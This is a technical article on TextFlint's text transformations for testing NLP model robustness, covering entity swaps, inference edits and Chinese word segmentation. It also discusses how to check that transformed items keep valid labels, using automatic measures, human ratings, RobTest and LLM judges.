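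Replacing a name with one that could also belong to another category is a good test, but it is fair only when the context shows which category is meant. "Jordan told reporters that he would retire" clearly concerns a person. If "Ellis, 4th" in a list of race results becomes "Jordan, 4th", a careful reader could not tell whether the runner or the country came fourth, yet the label still has to be "person". This transformation's output needs reading more than that of any other name transformation before anyone trusts the score.

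OOV stands for "out of vocabulary", meaning words that were not in a model's training data. The transformation works like CrossCategory but uses a different list. TextFlint downloads that list ready-made and doesn't compare it with the training data of the model under test. Some names on the list could appear in that data, so a good OOV score is weaker evidence that the model can handle new names than the term "out of vocabulary" suggests.

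Wang and colleagues describe SwapLonger as a transformation that finds acronyms and spells them out, but the code replaces each person, organisation or place, whether or not it is an acronym, with a random entry from a list of long names of the same type. "USTC" could become any organisation with a long name. A drop in a model's score under SwapLonger may come from the new name's length or its unfamiliarity, so it is weak evidence about how the model handles acronyms.

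All three skip any name that isn't a person, organisation or place, such as a nationality or the title of a film. TextFlint's EntTypos covers every type. It picks one word at random in each name and makes one error in it, by default never in the first letter, so "Shanghai" might become "Shenghai" while the label stays the same. EntTypos is the right choice for testing misspelled names, because ordinary Typos spreads its errors over the whole text, and a comment in the code suggests that the developers meant universal transformations to leave names unchanged.

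ConcatSent joins several items into one longer text and keeps their tags unchanged. It tests whether nearby unrelated sentences disrupt the model's predictions. Because it alters no words, it is the least likely transformation in this group to make the labels wrong.

### Distracting a model that answers questions

In TextFlint's reading comprehension task, a model gets a passage and a question and must pick out the words in the passage that answer the question. The label is the answer and its position.

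AddSentDiverse adds a misleading sentence that resembles the question. Suppose the passage says "The museum opened in Leeds in 1962" and the question is "Where did the museum open?" The added sentence might be "The gallery opened in Bristol in 1975." A model that looks for words from the question near a place name could answer "Bristol". The correct answer is still "Leeds", but its position in the passage changes if the new sentence comes first. For this task TextFlint loads tables of related words and their parts of speech, which would help it find substitutes such as "gallery" for "museum". The label is valid only if the new sentence doesn't answer the question. "The institution opened in Bristol" would be a poor distractor, because a reader might think the institution is the museum.

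ModifyPos changes where the answer comes in the passage, to test whether a model has learned, for example, that answers tend to come early. The answer stays the same, but its position has to be updated. Moving sentences can separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, so a passage might begin with "She opened it in 1962" before naming her.

PerturbAnswer changes the part of the passage that contains the answer while trying to preserve its meaning. Wang and colleagues describe answers "perturbed into unseen patterns", which implies that the answer's wording can change. If it does, the label has to change by rule to match. If the passage now has "a physician from Leeds" and the answer key still has "a doctor from Leeds", exact-match scoring will count a correct answer as wrong. It's worth checking in the saved files that every answer in the key appears in its passage.

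TextFlint can also rewrite the question without changing the passage. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) used two such transformations, one based on back-translation and one on a masked language model. Both keep the original answer, but the masked language model can turn the question into a different one by changing a single word, which is also a risk with MLMSuggestion.

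### Rewriting pairs of sentences

Natural language inference examples are harder to transform than those for the other tasks, because the label depends on how two sentences relate. Changing one word in either sentence can change the label.

SwapAnt replaces a word with its opposite so that the premise and hypothesis contradict each other, and the intended label is "contradiction". SwapWord is a similar transformation for sentence matching (deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing). It finds the WordNet sense of a word that best fits the context and swaps in an opposite of that sense, following a 2018 set of stress tests for inference. The new pair is labeled 0, for "different meaning".

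The "contradiction" label is correct if the two sentences matched before the swap. For example, "The shop closes early" contradicts "The shop closes late". But if the premise is "The shop sells bread" and the hypothesis is "The shop closes early", the correct label is "neutral", and it remains neutral after "early" becomes "late". A quick look at the saved pairs will show whether the sentences were close enough before the swap.

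Chen and colleagues describe NumWord as replacing numbers with different ones, and the intended label is again "contradiction". "Mr Zhang has 20 students" and "Mr Zhang has 10 students" look contradictory, although on a strict reading anyone with 20 students also has 10. The labelling problem is worse with phrases such as "more than". If a town has more than 500 residents, it also has more than 300, so changing 500 to 300 in the hypothesis should leave the label as "entailment".

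AddSent adds irrelevant text and keeps the label. As with InsertAdv, keeping the label is sound if the text goes into the premise. If the text adds a claim to the hypothesis that the premise doesn't support, an "entailment" label becomes wrong.

Overlap generates new pairs, apparently from templates, instead of rewriting test items. In each pair, the hypothesis repeats most of the premise but means something else. For example, "The judges heard the actors resigned" means that the judges learned of a resignation, so it doesn't entail "The judges heard the actors". A model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will get this wrong. The labels should be reliable because the sentence pattern determines them. Since there are no original items to score, an Overlap result can't be expressed as a drop.

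### One edit, four tasks

The task has to be considered before choosing a transformation, as the effect of a single antonym shows. For example, SwapAnt might change "The service was slow" to "The service was quick".

| Task | What the correct answer depends on | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | "Slow" and "quick" are both adjectives | None |
| Named entity recognition | The sentence contains no names | None |
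| Aspect-based sentiment analysis | The opinion of the service | "Negative" becomes "positive" |
| Natural language inference, with the premise "Guests waited an hour for their drinks" | Whether the sentence follows from the premise | "Entailment" becomes "contradiction" |

Wang and colleagues recommend SwapAnt and the addition or removal of negation for part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition and parsing, because these tasks depend on grammar rather than meaning. Negation can still change the correct tags. When "John lives in Ireland" becomes "John doesn't live in Ireland", a tagging scheme that distinguishes verb forms needs a different tag for "live" than for "lives".

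Some transformations make sense only for tasks such as part-of-speech tagging. SwapMultiPOS replaces a word with one that can be several parts of speech, turning "There is an apple on the desk" into "There is an imponderable on the desk". The new sentence is too absurd to test sentiment analysis or inference, but it works for tagging because a reader can still tell that "imponderable" is a noun.

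The word "universal" is therefore misleading, because the labels may be wrong even when TextFlint will run a transformation on a task. SwapAnt and ReverseNeg, which makes an affirmative sentence negative or the reverse, both count as universal. Wang and colleagues' human ratings include SwapAnt applied to restaurant reviews, where it might reverse the opinion that the label describes.

### Choosing a set

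The first step is to state the failure of interest precisely enough to rule out some transformations. For example, a company that uses named entity recognition to find customers' names in emails may want to know whether the model misses misspelled names, which EntTypos can test. If the concern is that the model misses the names of new customers, the company could use OOV or, better, a list of names that it knows are absent from the model's training data. OOV doesn't accept such a list, but SwapLonger does, and nothing in its code requires the names to be long.

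As a control, the company can run SwapLonger once with new names and once with names that are common in the training data. If the model does equally badly both times, the cause is probably a side effect of replacing names, such as a surname that no longer matches the one in the signature, rather than the names being new.

The next step is to check the label rule. For EntTypos, the rule holds if a misspelled name is still a name, which it nearly always is. For the company's own list, it holds if every entry belongs to the type it is filed under. Reading about 50 items with their new labels will usually expose a rule that doesn't fit, and it is better to drop such a transformation than to try to allow for its errors when reading the score.

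The number of items a transformation can change also matters, because accuracy on a small test set is imprecise. In a sample report in TextFlint's slides, the number ranges from 190 to about 3,450 across universal transformations. It can be very small for inference. Wang and colleagues don't give it for SwapAnt, but every accuracy they report for that transformation corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 255, so the test set almost certainly had 255 of the nearly 10,000 available pairs. With 255 pairs, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, which is precise enough to detect a large drop but not to rank two similar models.

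The last step is to set the strength. For Ocr, Typos and similar transformations, users can set trans_p to roughly match the error rate in real text. The task-specific transformations for names have no such setting. EntTypos makes one error in every name, and the three name-swapping transformations replace every person, organisation and place name. Their results therefore show how a model performs when every name is affected, which is rare in practice.

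A user can correct for that afterwards. Suppose the company's model finds 95% of correctly spelled names but only 75% of misspelled ones, and customers misspell one name in ten. The share of names it would find in real emails is:

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 75% = 93%

The drop of 20 points under EntTypos would then cost the company about two names in every hundred.

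## Testing Chinese models

Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so many programs that process Chinese begin by dividing each sentence into words. This step, called Chinese word segmentation, is the only Chinese task among TextFlint's original 12. Segmentation mistakes carry over to later steps. For example, a program that looks for people's names will have trouble finding a name that the segmenter has split.

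### Why word boundaries are hard to find

Wang and colleagues name two main obstacles to dividing Chinese text into words, ambiguity and new words. In an intersection ambiguity, a character could belong to the word on its left or the word on its right. For instance, 研究生命起源 ("to study the origin of life") should be divided into 研究 (study) / 生命 (life) / 起源 (origin), but its first three characters, 研究生, also form the word for "graduate student". In a combinatorial ambiguity, the same characters form one word in some sentences and two in others. For example, 才能 can be one word meaning "talent" or two meaning "only then can".

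New words are harder to spot in Chinese than in English, where even an unfamiliar word has a space on each side. A new Chinese name is a string of familiar characters, many of which are also words by themselves.

TextFlint's format for Chinese word segmentation gives each character one of four labels: B for the beginning of a word, M for the middle, E for the end and S for a single-character word. The example in TextFlint's code is 小明好想送Jo圣诞礼物, "Xiao Ming really wants to give Jo a Christmas present". It divides into 小明 / 好想 / 送 / Jo / 圣诞 / 礼物, so its labels are BE, BE, S, BE, BE, BE. If users leave out the labels and put spaces between the words, TextFlint works out the labels itself.

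Because the labels record only word boundaries, a transformation can change the meaning of a sentence without making them wrong. However, Chinese datasets define words differently, so they place boundaries in different places. TextFlint follows the rules of CTB6, the sixth version of the Penn Chinese Treebank, a large collection of hand-annotated text. If a team's data follow other rules, some of the new labels may not match its own.

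### The segmentation transformations

| Transformation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SwapName | 我朝小明挥了挥手 (I waved at Xiao Ming) | 我朝向明挥了挥手 (I waved at Xiang Ming) |
| SwapNum | 九百 (900) | 八百九十九 (899) |
| SwapVerb | 看 (look) | 看一看 (have a look) |
| SwapContraction | 央视 (short name of China Central Television) | 中央电视台 (its full name) |
| SwapSyn | 先生过奖了 (You overpraise me, sir) | 先生过誉了 (the same meaning) |

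SwapName creates an intersection ambiguity. In the example, 朝 means "toward" and 向 is the surname Xiang, but together they form the word 朝向, which also means "toward". The correct division is still 我 / 朝 / 向明, but a segmenter may treat 朝向 as one word and produce 我 / 朝向 / 明. TextFlint's code looks for surnames that complete a word with up to five of the preceding characters. It can also change the last character of the name so that the character forms a word with the text that follows.

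The example is harsh because the wrong division also makes sense, as "I waved towards Ming." Most readers would probably still see the name Xiang Ming, since a Chinese name rarely has just one character, but some sentences of this kind may be truly ambiguous. SwapName changes a name only if the original labels mark it as one word, so it skips names that a dataset splits into surname and given name.

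SwapNum makes a number longer by replacing it with another number, an approximate one such as 八百九十余 (890-odd), or a range such as 三至五 (three to five). The value does not matter here, unlike in English inference, where changing a number can change the answer. The code labels each result as one word, which is doubtful for ranges because a dataset could reasonably treat "three to five" as three words.

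SwapVerb relies on the way Chinese speakers repeat a verb to make an action sound brief or casual. Wang and colleagues list 看看, 看一看, 看了看 and 看了一看 as variants of 看. The published code makes only the second of these patterns, but adds another that splits a two-character verb by inserting 了个. It can't produce the paper's example because it repeats a verb only if the word's second part is a noun.

The verb 洗澡, "to take a bath", does fit. If it is on both of TextFlint's verb lists, the code chooses at random between 洗一洗澡, which it labels as one four-character word, and 洗了个澡, which it labels as four separate words. The second label looks right, but the first is questionable because a reader could well divide the phrase into 洗一洗 and 澡. SwapVerb's labels need checking more than those of the other four transformations.

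SwapContraction, which Wang and colleagues call SwapAcronym in their description, replaces a short name with the full one. Their example turns 中国 (China) into 中华人民共和国 (People's Republic of China). The code takes the new word boundaries from a dictionary that stores each full name already divided into words. If the dictionary divided the country's name into three words and a team's data treated it as one, a segmenter trained on that data would be marked wrong for a correct answer.

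SwapSyn replaces a word with a synonym but keeps the original segmentation labels, so the synonym must have the same number of characters. A synonym for the wrong sense of the word, a common problem in English, does no harm here if the word boundaries stay the same. SwapSyn tests whether the segmenter can handle a less familiar word.

The code also includes CnMLM, a transformation missing from the paper's results. It uses a Chinese version of BERT to turn 看书 (read books) into 看报纸 (read newspapers), for example, and TextFlint changes the labels from one word to two, a verb and a noun. The human ratings in the paper don't cover any of the segmentation transformations, so someone who reads Chinese should check a sample of the transformed text before using these transformations.

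### Eight segmenters on CTB6

Wang and colleagues tested eight segmenters on CTB6. Two of them match text against a dictionary. Forward maximum matching starts at the left, takes the longest word it can find, and repeats from there. Given 研究生命起源, it would wrongly begin with 研究生 ("graduate student"). Backward maximum matching starts at the right and would segment that text correctly. In the SwapName example, forward matching would wrongly treat 朝向 as one word, and so would backward matching unless 向明 were in the dictionary.

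The other six learn from labelled sentences. One is a conditional random field (CRF), a statistical method that scores whole sequences of labels, and five are neural networks published between 2015 and 2020. The last two columns of the table below show the average drop for each of the two groups.

| Transformation | Average original F1 (%) | Average drop (points) | Drop for dictionary methods | Drop for trained models |
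|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwapName | 91.52 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 2.94 |
| SwapNum | 91.75 | 4.88 | 3.77 | 5.24 |
| SwapVerb | 89.76 | 4.20 | 3.87 | 4.31 |
| SwapContraction | 92.26 | 5.83 | 5.23 | 6.04 |
| SwapSyn | 91.73 | 2.43 | 4.69 | 1.67 |

The SwapSyn results separate the dictionary methods from the trained models most clearly. A dictionary method can't recognise a word that isn't in its dictionary, while a trained model can often infer the boundaries from the surrounding characters. On SwapNum and SwapContraction, the trained models' scores fell more than those of the dictionary methods. That may be partly because the dictionary methods already got many long words wrong, so their scores had less room to fall.

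Scores fell by an average of 4.88% on SwapNum and 5.83% on SwapContraction, though Wang and colleagues introduce these figures with "up to". The largest drop was 7.70 points, for a 2016 neural model by Cai and Zhao on SwapNum. A 2017 model by Cai and colleagues lost 7.29 points on the same test, and none of the other six lost more than 4.66. The two models may share a weakness with long words. A built-in limit on word length would cause this, but the results alone can't confirm it.

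The tests would rarely have changed anyone's choice of segmenter. Sub-CWS, a 2019 neural model, had the highest original F1 in every column of the results and the highest transformed F1 in four of the five. The exception was SwapContraction, where the 2016 model scored highest on the transformed text.

### Why the drops are so small

These drops are much smaller than many of the English ones, but the scores count different things. RevTgt, for example, lowered average accuracy on restaurant reviews by about 56 points, but there each aspect has only one answer, so a single mistake loses the whole item. In segmentation, F1 counts every word in the sentence, and a transformation usually changes only a few of them.

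Suppose a segmenter divides a 25-word sentence perfectly until SwapName changes one name. It then produces 朝向 / 明 instead of 朝 / 向明. It still outputs 25 words, of which 23 are right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 92%. Even if it made this mistake in every sentence, its F1 would fall by only eight points. More generally:

drop in F1 ≈ 100 × share of sentences with a new error × words lost per error ÷ words per sentence

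If each sentence has 25 words and each error loses two of them, the average SwapName drop of 3.16 points would mean a new error in about 40% of the sentences. A drop of three points can therefore hide frequent failures on the names themselves. The 40% isn't an estimate of the real failure rate, because the sentence length is an assumption and some sentences contain several names.

Named entity recognition in English also uses F1, but its score counts only names, and CrossCategory replaces most of them. CrossCategory lowered average F1 from 91.06% to 44.28%. Comparing this drop with one in segmentation gives little evidence about whether Chinese models are more robust.

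A more useful score for segmentation would be the share of changed words whose boundaries the model gets right, compared with the same share for the words they replaced. A user can calculate this from TextFlint's saved files. For SwapName, the count should include the words on either side of the name, because the typical error also misplaces a boundary of one of those words.

### How much of TextFlint works in Chinese

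TextFlint's generator loads the 20 universal transformations for every task except Chinese word segmentation, which was the only Chinese task at the time. The documented code therefore doesn't support Wang and colleagues' description of these transformations as applicable to multiple languages. The same condition in the code stops the general subpopulations from loading for that task.

Most of the universal transformations would not work on Chinese. According to TextFlint's package page, several of them depend on WordNet or on lists of English spelling mistakes and contractions. Others change verb tenses or capital letters, which Chinese doesn't have. BackTrans and MLMSuggestion could work in principle, but they would need Chinese models. Loading Chinese reviews as an ordinary sentiment dataset doesn't solve the problem, because the generator uses an English text processor by default.

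TextFlint has a separate Chinese processor. It can divide text, recognise names and tag parts of speech, which is enough for the segmentation transformations. SwapName, for instance, uses it to find people's names.

A later release supports six Chinese tasks, with 15 universal and 12 task-specific transformations, according to Safety CLI's *New Features*, a copy of TextFlint's release notes. The notes name four of the tasks (reading comprehension, semantic matching, named entity recognition and sentiment analysis), but they don't name the transformations or make clear whether segmentation is one of the six. The package page for version 0.0.4 lists only segmentation, so it helps to check which tasks the installed version supports before running a Chinese test.

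The segmentation tests notably omit typing errors. Many people type Chinese by entering the sound of a word and choosing characters from a list, so they typically make mistakes by picking a character with the same pronunciation, such as 再 (again) for 在 (at). TextAttack can swap characters that sound alike or look alike. It can also replace words with synonyms from HowNet, a Chinese and English dictionary of word meanings. A team testing a chatbot or search engine on hastily typed Chinese may find TextAttack's transformations more useful than TextFlint's segmentation tests.

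Wang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that support for other languages was under development. The only sign of this is in the same release notes, which list new transformations for machine translation between English and German. German text is included only as half of a translation pair. The notes list no German sentiment or named entity task, and TextFlint's documentation lists text processors only for English and Chinese.

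The label "multilingual" overstated TextFlint's language coverage in 2021, when 11 of the 12 tasks were in English and only five of the advertised 60 task-specific transformations were for Chinese. "Bilingual" would be a fair description after the later release. Someone testing a Japanese or Arabic model could use TextFlint's framework, but would have to supply the language processing and write the transformations themselves.

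## Checking that the transformed text is acceptable and keeps its label

A transformed text may be too garbled for anyone to answer, or it may read well but carry the wrong label. The second fault is harder to spot, and it causes a model's correct answers to be counted as errors. TextFlint measures text quality automatically, and Wang and colleagues paid people to rate a large sample of the output, but both checks mostly concern how the text reads.

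### The five automatic measures

TextFlint's Validator scores the transformed texts so that users can filter out the worst ones. It offers five measures, but filtering by any of them can remove good texts or keep bad ones.

| Measure | What it calculates | Good change it may reject | Bad change it may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How badly GPT-2 predicts the new text | A typing error | Any fluent sentence, whatever its label |
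| Words replaced | How much of the original wording survives | A full paraphrase | An added "not" |
| Edit distance | How many characters differ | "happy" to "delighted" (nine edits) | "happy" to "unhappy" (two edits) |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | How close the two texts are when an encoder turns each into a list of numbers | A harmless change of subject | Two nouns that trade places |
| BLEU | How many short word sequences the two texts share | A full paraphrase | One crucial word changed in a long text |

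Perplexity is the only one of the five metrics that doesn't use the original text. BLEU comes from machine translation, where researchers use it to compare a program's output with a human translation.

The second measure works differently from its name. Wang and colleagues call it a "word replacement ratio", but the code of TextFlint counts the words that survive:

score = longest series of words shared in the same order ÷ number of words in the original

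An unchanged text scores 1, so a filter has to reject low scores. Inserted words don't affect the score, so "The food was not good" also scores 1 against "The food was good". For edit distance, TextFlint divides the number of edits by the length of the sentence, so an unchanged text scores 0 and a filter has to reject high scores.

TextFlint's tutorial *5 Validator* compares several sentences with "There is a book on the desk." The similarity scores below are from the tutorial. The last column applies the formula above, counting the full stop as a word.

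| New sentence | Embedding similarity | Share of words kept |
|---|---|---|
| There is a book on the floor. | 0.934 | 0.875 |
| There is a cookie on the desk. | 0.844 | 0.875 |
| There is a desk on the book. | 0.975 | 0.750 |
| There desk a on the is a book. | 0.880 | 0.625 |

Of the four sentences, the one that puts the desk on the book gets the highest similarity score, and the scrambled sentence scores higher than the one about the cookie. Suppose the original sentence is both the premise and the hypothesis of an inference item, so the label is "entailment". If a transformation changes the hypothesis to "There is a desk on the book," the label becomes wrong, but a filter with a similarity threshold of 0.9 would keep the item. The same filter would discard the cookie sentence, even though it would be fine in a sentiment test because it is as neutral as the original.

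BLEU would do better on the desk-and-book example, because only three of the new sentence's seven two-word sequences occur in the original, but it would also penalise a good paraphrase. Combining the measures doesn't solve the problem, since none of them depends on the task or the label. For a transformation such as RevTgt, which is meant to reverse an opinion, high similarity isn't the right goal.

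The tutorial concludes that similarity falls as a transformation replaces more words. That is probably true, but its demonstration stops with a programming error before it produces a score.

### What the human raters scored

Wang and colleagues also had people evaluate 100 randomly chosen pairs of original and transformed texts for each transformation or combination. Three native speakers, hired through Amazon's task marketplace, Mechanical Turk, rated each text from 1 to 5 for plausibility and grammaticality, and the team averaged their scores.

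On average, grammaticality fell from 3.947 to 3.825 and plausibility from 3.847 to 3.792. These drops are small on a five-point scale, but individual results varied widely.

| Transformation | Task | Plausibility | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocr | Aspect-based sentiment | 4.12 → 4.03 | 4.15 → 3.12 |
| Typos | Aspect-based sentiment | 4.11 → 4.07 | 3.89 → 3.17 |
| SwapAnt | Aspect-based sentiment | 4.09 → 4.03 | 4.01 → 3.77 |
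| SwapSyn (embedding version) | Inference | 3.79 → 3.46 | 3.68 → 3.67 |
| ConcatSent | Named entities | 4.14 → 3.54 | 3.84 → 3.81 |
| CrossCategory | Named entities | 3.48 → 3.44 | 3.41 → 3.32 |
| SwapEnt-LowFreq | Relation extraction | 3.34 → 3.56 | 3.94 → 4.05 |

Ocr lowers grammaticality the most, by 1.03 points. Scanning errors are supposed to look like errors, and the raters still found the reviews almost as plausible as before, so the drop isn't a reason to reject the transformation. ConcatSent joins unrelated sentences, which leaves the grammar intact but makes the text as a whole make less sense.

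Grammaticality ratings fell for the sentiment transformations that use lists of films and people. Wang and colleagues found that these lists contained ordinary phrases such as "go home", and they suggest this is one reason for the drop. A program that takes "go home" for a film title could replace it in "I wanted to go home" and make the sentence ungrammatical.

A small change in score for one transformation probably means little. SwapEnt-LowFreq puts rarer names into sentences used for relation extraction (working out how two named things are connected). The sentences' plausibility score rose by 0.22, though rarer names seem unlikely to make a sentence more plausible. Average plausibility scores also varied across five samples of original named entity texts, from 3.48 to 4.14, a larger difference than nearly all the changes that the transformations caused. Different raters may have judged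 different samples, or some samples may have contained odder sentences.

### Where the published figures disagree

The two papers give different totals for rated texts, about 50,000 and 100,000. The short paper's abstract describes the 100,000 as transformed data, so the difference doesn't seem to come from one paper counting pairs and the other counting single texts.

The printed tables cover far fewer texts than either figure. The long paper's tables contain 91 combinations of a transformation and a task, which at 100 pairs each is about 18,000 texts, so most of the ratings behind the averages are not in print. Across the 90 combinations that have both an original and a transformed score, grammaticality falls from about 3.76 to 3.66. Both scores are well below the published averages, but the drop of 0.11 is close to the published 0.12. The tables therefore support the claim that grammaticality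 fell only slightly on average, although the exact averages can't be reproduced.

The short paper also contradicts itself about the largest drop in plausibility. Wang and colleagues give it as 0.48, for SwapSyn on Chinese word segmentation, but their table shows ConcatSent falling from 4.14 to 3.54, a drop of 0.60. The error doesn't change much in practice.

That 0.48 is also the only rating of Chinese text in either paper. Wang and colleagues describe their raters as native speakers without naming the language, and don't explain how they recruited Chinese speakers on an American platform. These missing details matter most for the segmentation transformations, whose ratings the team didn't tabulate.

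Neither paper reports how often the three raters agreed. Ratings of 4, 4 and 4 have the same average as 5, 5 and 2, but in the second case one rater may have noticed a serious fault. Without a measure of agreement, it is hard to know how much to trust a change of a tenth of a point.

### Readable text can still have the wrong label

Even perfect ratings would give almost no evidence on the main question, whether the labels are correct, because Wang and colleagues' raters judged only whether a text made sense and was grammatical. "The soup was cold" is a natural English sentence whether its label is "negative" or "positive". Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the ratings that results based on the transformed texts are persuasive, and they use the ratings to assign a confidence score to each result. High ratings do make it less likely that a model failed because the text was unreadable.

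CrossCategory is a good example because the raters' scores barely fell, by 0.04 for plausibility and 0.09 for grammaticality. A list of race results reads no worse when "Jordan" could be either a runner or the country. A useful check would have been to ask the raters what type of name "Jordan" was and reject the item if they disagreed.

The embedding version of SwapSyn can make a label wrong in ways that fluency ratings would not reveal. Suppose the premise is "The shop sells cheap shoes" and the hypothesis is "The shop sells inexpensive shoes." If the program replaces "inexpensive" with "expensive", the hypothesis contradicts the premise, but the label is still "entailment". Both sentences deserve a 5 for grammaticality and plausibility. On restaurant reviews, the plausibility rating even rose slightly after SwapSyn, from 4.02 to 4.11.

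PerturbAnswer's labels are valid only if the answer key matches the rewritten passage. The published tables don't include this transformation, since they list only universal transformations for reading comprehension, and a rater who saw just the passage could not have spotted a mismatch. TextFlint's text-handling code, which represents sentences as trees of phrases, is heavily borrowed from an earlier project, adversarial-squad, according to the code comments in the *MRC Sample Class*. If PerturbAnswer relies on those trees, a parsing mistake could also cut an answer in the wrong place.

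Of the five tasks in the long paper's main results, only named entity recognition has task-specific transformations in the rating tables. RevTgt, AddSentDiverse and NumWord cause some of the paper's largest performance drops, but like PerturbAnswer, they have no published ratings.

### The case for trusting the rules

Wang and colleagues reasonably reply that the label follows from the design of the rule. They choose edits that can't affect the answer, or that change it in a known way, and they limit some rules to tasks where this holds, such as SwapMultiPOS to part-of-speech tagging. SwapPrefix, another tagging transformation, turns "pre-fixed" into "trans-fixed". The team excluded the few English prefixes that can change a word's part of speech, such as the "en-" that turns "danger" into "endanger".

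This kind of reasoning can be better evidence than a survey. For example, changing "will not" to "won't" clearly doesn't change the sentiment of a review, so there is no need for three raters to confirm it. The reasoning is strongest where the label depends on grammar or the edit changes only spelling.

A transformation's design is weaker evidence that its labels are correct when its rule relies on a word list or on an assumption about the original item. A synonym rule depends on the quality of its synonyms, and SwapAnt's "contradiction" label depends on the two sentences having matched before the swap. The code also has to carry out the rule correctly, and RevTgt's code doesn't always do so for neutral aspects. Someone still has to read the output of these transformations to check the labels.

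### How often word substitutions go wrong

The best independent evidence concerns adversarial attacks, which make similar edits but search for ones that fool a model. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (2023), Chen, Gao and colleagues, who are not the team that tested GPT-3.5, had people judge the output of three attacks. Only 20.0% of the texts from a synonym attack were valid, compared with 25.5% for an attack that took replacement words from a language model and 31.5% for one that added typing errors. They cite three earlier studies, one by the creators of TextAttack, that also found many invalid texts.

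They then tested how the amount of editing affects validity. For each kind and amount of edit, three annotators saw 50 original texts with their labels, along with the edited versions that had fooled the model. The annotators voted on whether the label still held and whether the meaning of the relevant part survived. The table gives the percentage of valid texts.

| Kind of edit | 5% changed | 10% changed | 30% changed | 50% changed |
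|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 |
| Words from a language model | 46 | 44 | 32 | 20 |
| Word endings, such as tense | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Typing errors, one per affected word | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| Typing errors without that limit | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 |

The percentages in the column headings are shares of words, except in the last row, where they are shares of characters. Each cell is based on 50 texts, so figures near 50% could be off by about 14 points either way.

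The results for typing errors are reassuring for TextFlint. Its Typos transformation makes one error in each affected word and by default affects at most 30% of words, and the annotators accepted all 50 texts in that condition. The results for synonyms are worrying, because more than half of the texts failed even when only 5% of the words had changed.

More than half of the sampled SwapSyn texts had bad labels, but the share among all SwapSyn texts is probably lower, because Chen and colleagues sampled only texts that had fooled the model. When a change to a text changes its true answer, a good model is very likely to be marked wrong, because it is scored against the old answer. Suppose a synonym rule produces 1,000 texts and 50 of them have wrong labels. If the model gives the true answer to all 50 and makes 50 real mistakes on the other 950, the scoring program counts 100 errors. Half of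 those errors come from wrong labels, although 95% of all the labels are right. TextFlint's transformations don't select texts that fool a model, so their labels should be better than these figures suggest.

The annotators could also reject a correctly labeled text if its meaning had changed or it was hard to understand. So the study is strong evidence that synonym replacement needs checking, but it doesn't give an error rate for SwapSyn.

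### Limiting the amount of change

Chen and colleagues criticise TextFlint for filtering texts with a single similarity threshold. They give the example of a film review with "chancs" for "chances" and "takke" for "take". A similarity or perplexity filter might reject the review as unnatural, although people do write like that and the meaning is clear.

Their own toolkit, RobTest, controls how much an edit changes instead. It measures the degree of change as follows:

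- For most spelling and word edits, the number of changed words ÷ the total number of words
- For heavier, malicious spelling edits, the number of changed characters ÷ the total number of characters
- For edits to whole sentences, 1 − the embedding similarity of the two sentences

RobTest tests the model at several degrees of change and gives the most weight to the smallest changes, because those texts are the most likely to be valid. It starts with the score at the highest degree and repeatedly averages the running result with the score at the next lower degree. In one test, typing errors changed 5% of the characters, and RoBERTa-base withstood every variant tried on 35.5% of film reviews. That fell to 13.5% when 10% of the characters were changed and 2.1% when 20% were changed. The final score was 21.4, closer to the result for the lightest damage than to the result for the heaviest.

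The weighting can be adjusted with a number called β:

new result = β × previous result + (1 − β) × score at the next lower degree

Chen and colleagues advise a smaller β for high-stakes uses, to emphasise heavily changed texts. In their formula, however, a smaller β emphasises lightly changed texts, because the score for the lightest change enters last and a smaller β gives the last score more weight. Raising β would emphasise heavily changed texts.

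When RobTest's filters were compared against human judgements, the degree of change predicted validity better than similarity, grammar checks or perplexity. But the results also show the limits of this approach. Changing 5% of the words to synonyms reduced validity far more than changing the endings of half of them, so the kind of edit matters more than the amount. Replacing a single word, such as "love" with "hate", can reverse the label of a text of any length. For sentence edits, RobTest also relies on embedding similarity, which fails on the example of the desk and the book. Rewrites of sentence structure were valid only 28% of the time at the lowest degree tested.

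TextFlint users should run universal transformations at low strength first, because failing when one word in twenty has a typing error is better evidence of a model's weakness than failing when half the words do. Limiting the strength helps less with task-specific transformations, many of which have to change a particular word to work.

### Asking a language model about the meaning

A newer approach is to have a large language model judge each pair of original and changed texts. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that makes one small change to a text at a time, chosen from a catalogue of 68. Tran tested whether the changes preserved meaning by asking Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for three verdicts on each of 313 pairs.

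The judge said that changes meant to preserve meaning did so 67% of the time on average. As a control, Tran included changes known to alter the content, such as adding hidden instructions, and the average for these was 15%. Among the changes meant to preserve meaning, the rate was 100% for layout and punctuation style and averaged 74% for changes to words, such as typing errors and synonyms.

A judge could get a good result just by approving texts that had barely changed. Tran therefore also measured edit distance and found that the judge often accepted pairs with large surface differences. Embedding similarity would have been a less useful second measure because it tended to track the judge's verdicts and so added little new information.

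The evidence is thin, as Tran acknowledges, because all the pairs came from six input texts. The 67% average also means the judge rejected a third of the changes that were supposed to be safe. Tran attributes much of this rejection to particular groups of changes, such as those that add an emotional appeal to the start of a question. The judge may also approve changes it should reject. In one printed example, it approved a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", although the table cuts off the rest.

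This method can catch problems that TextFlint's raters were never asked about, but checking whether the meaning stayed the same isn't quite the right test. Replacing one person's name with another changes a sentence's meaning but leaves the entity label correct, and RevTgt is supposed to change the meaning. It would be better to have the judge do the task itself, with the stored label hidden, by answering a question such as "What is the writer's opinion of the burgers?" The user could then compare the judge's answers with the labels and read the items where they differ. Since a judge may make the same mistakes as the model under test, people should also read some of the items where the judge agrees with the label.

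### Auditing a sample before trusting a score

None of these methods replaces reading some of the items. A basic audit takes a few hours per transformation:

1. Draw a random sample from all the items that the transformation changed, not just those the model got wrong.
2. Mix in some unaltered items, so that errors already present in the dataset don't count against the transformation.
3. Hide the labels and the model's predictions. Have two people do the task from the new text alone, with "unclear" as a permitted answer.
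4. Compare their answers with the stored labels, and ask a third person to settle disagreements.
5. Count a label as invalid if the final answer differs from it or is "unclear".

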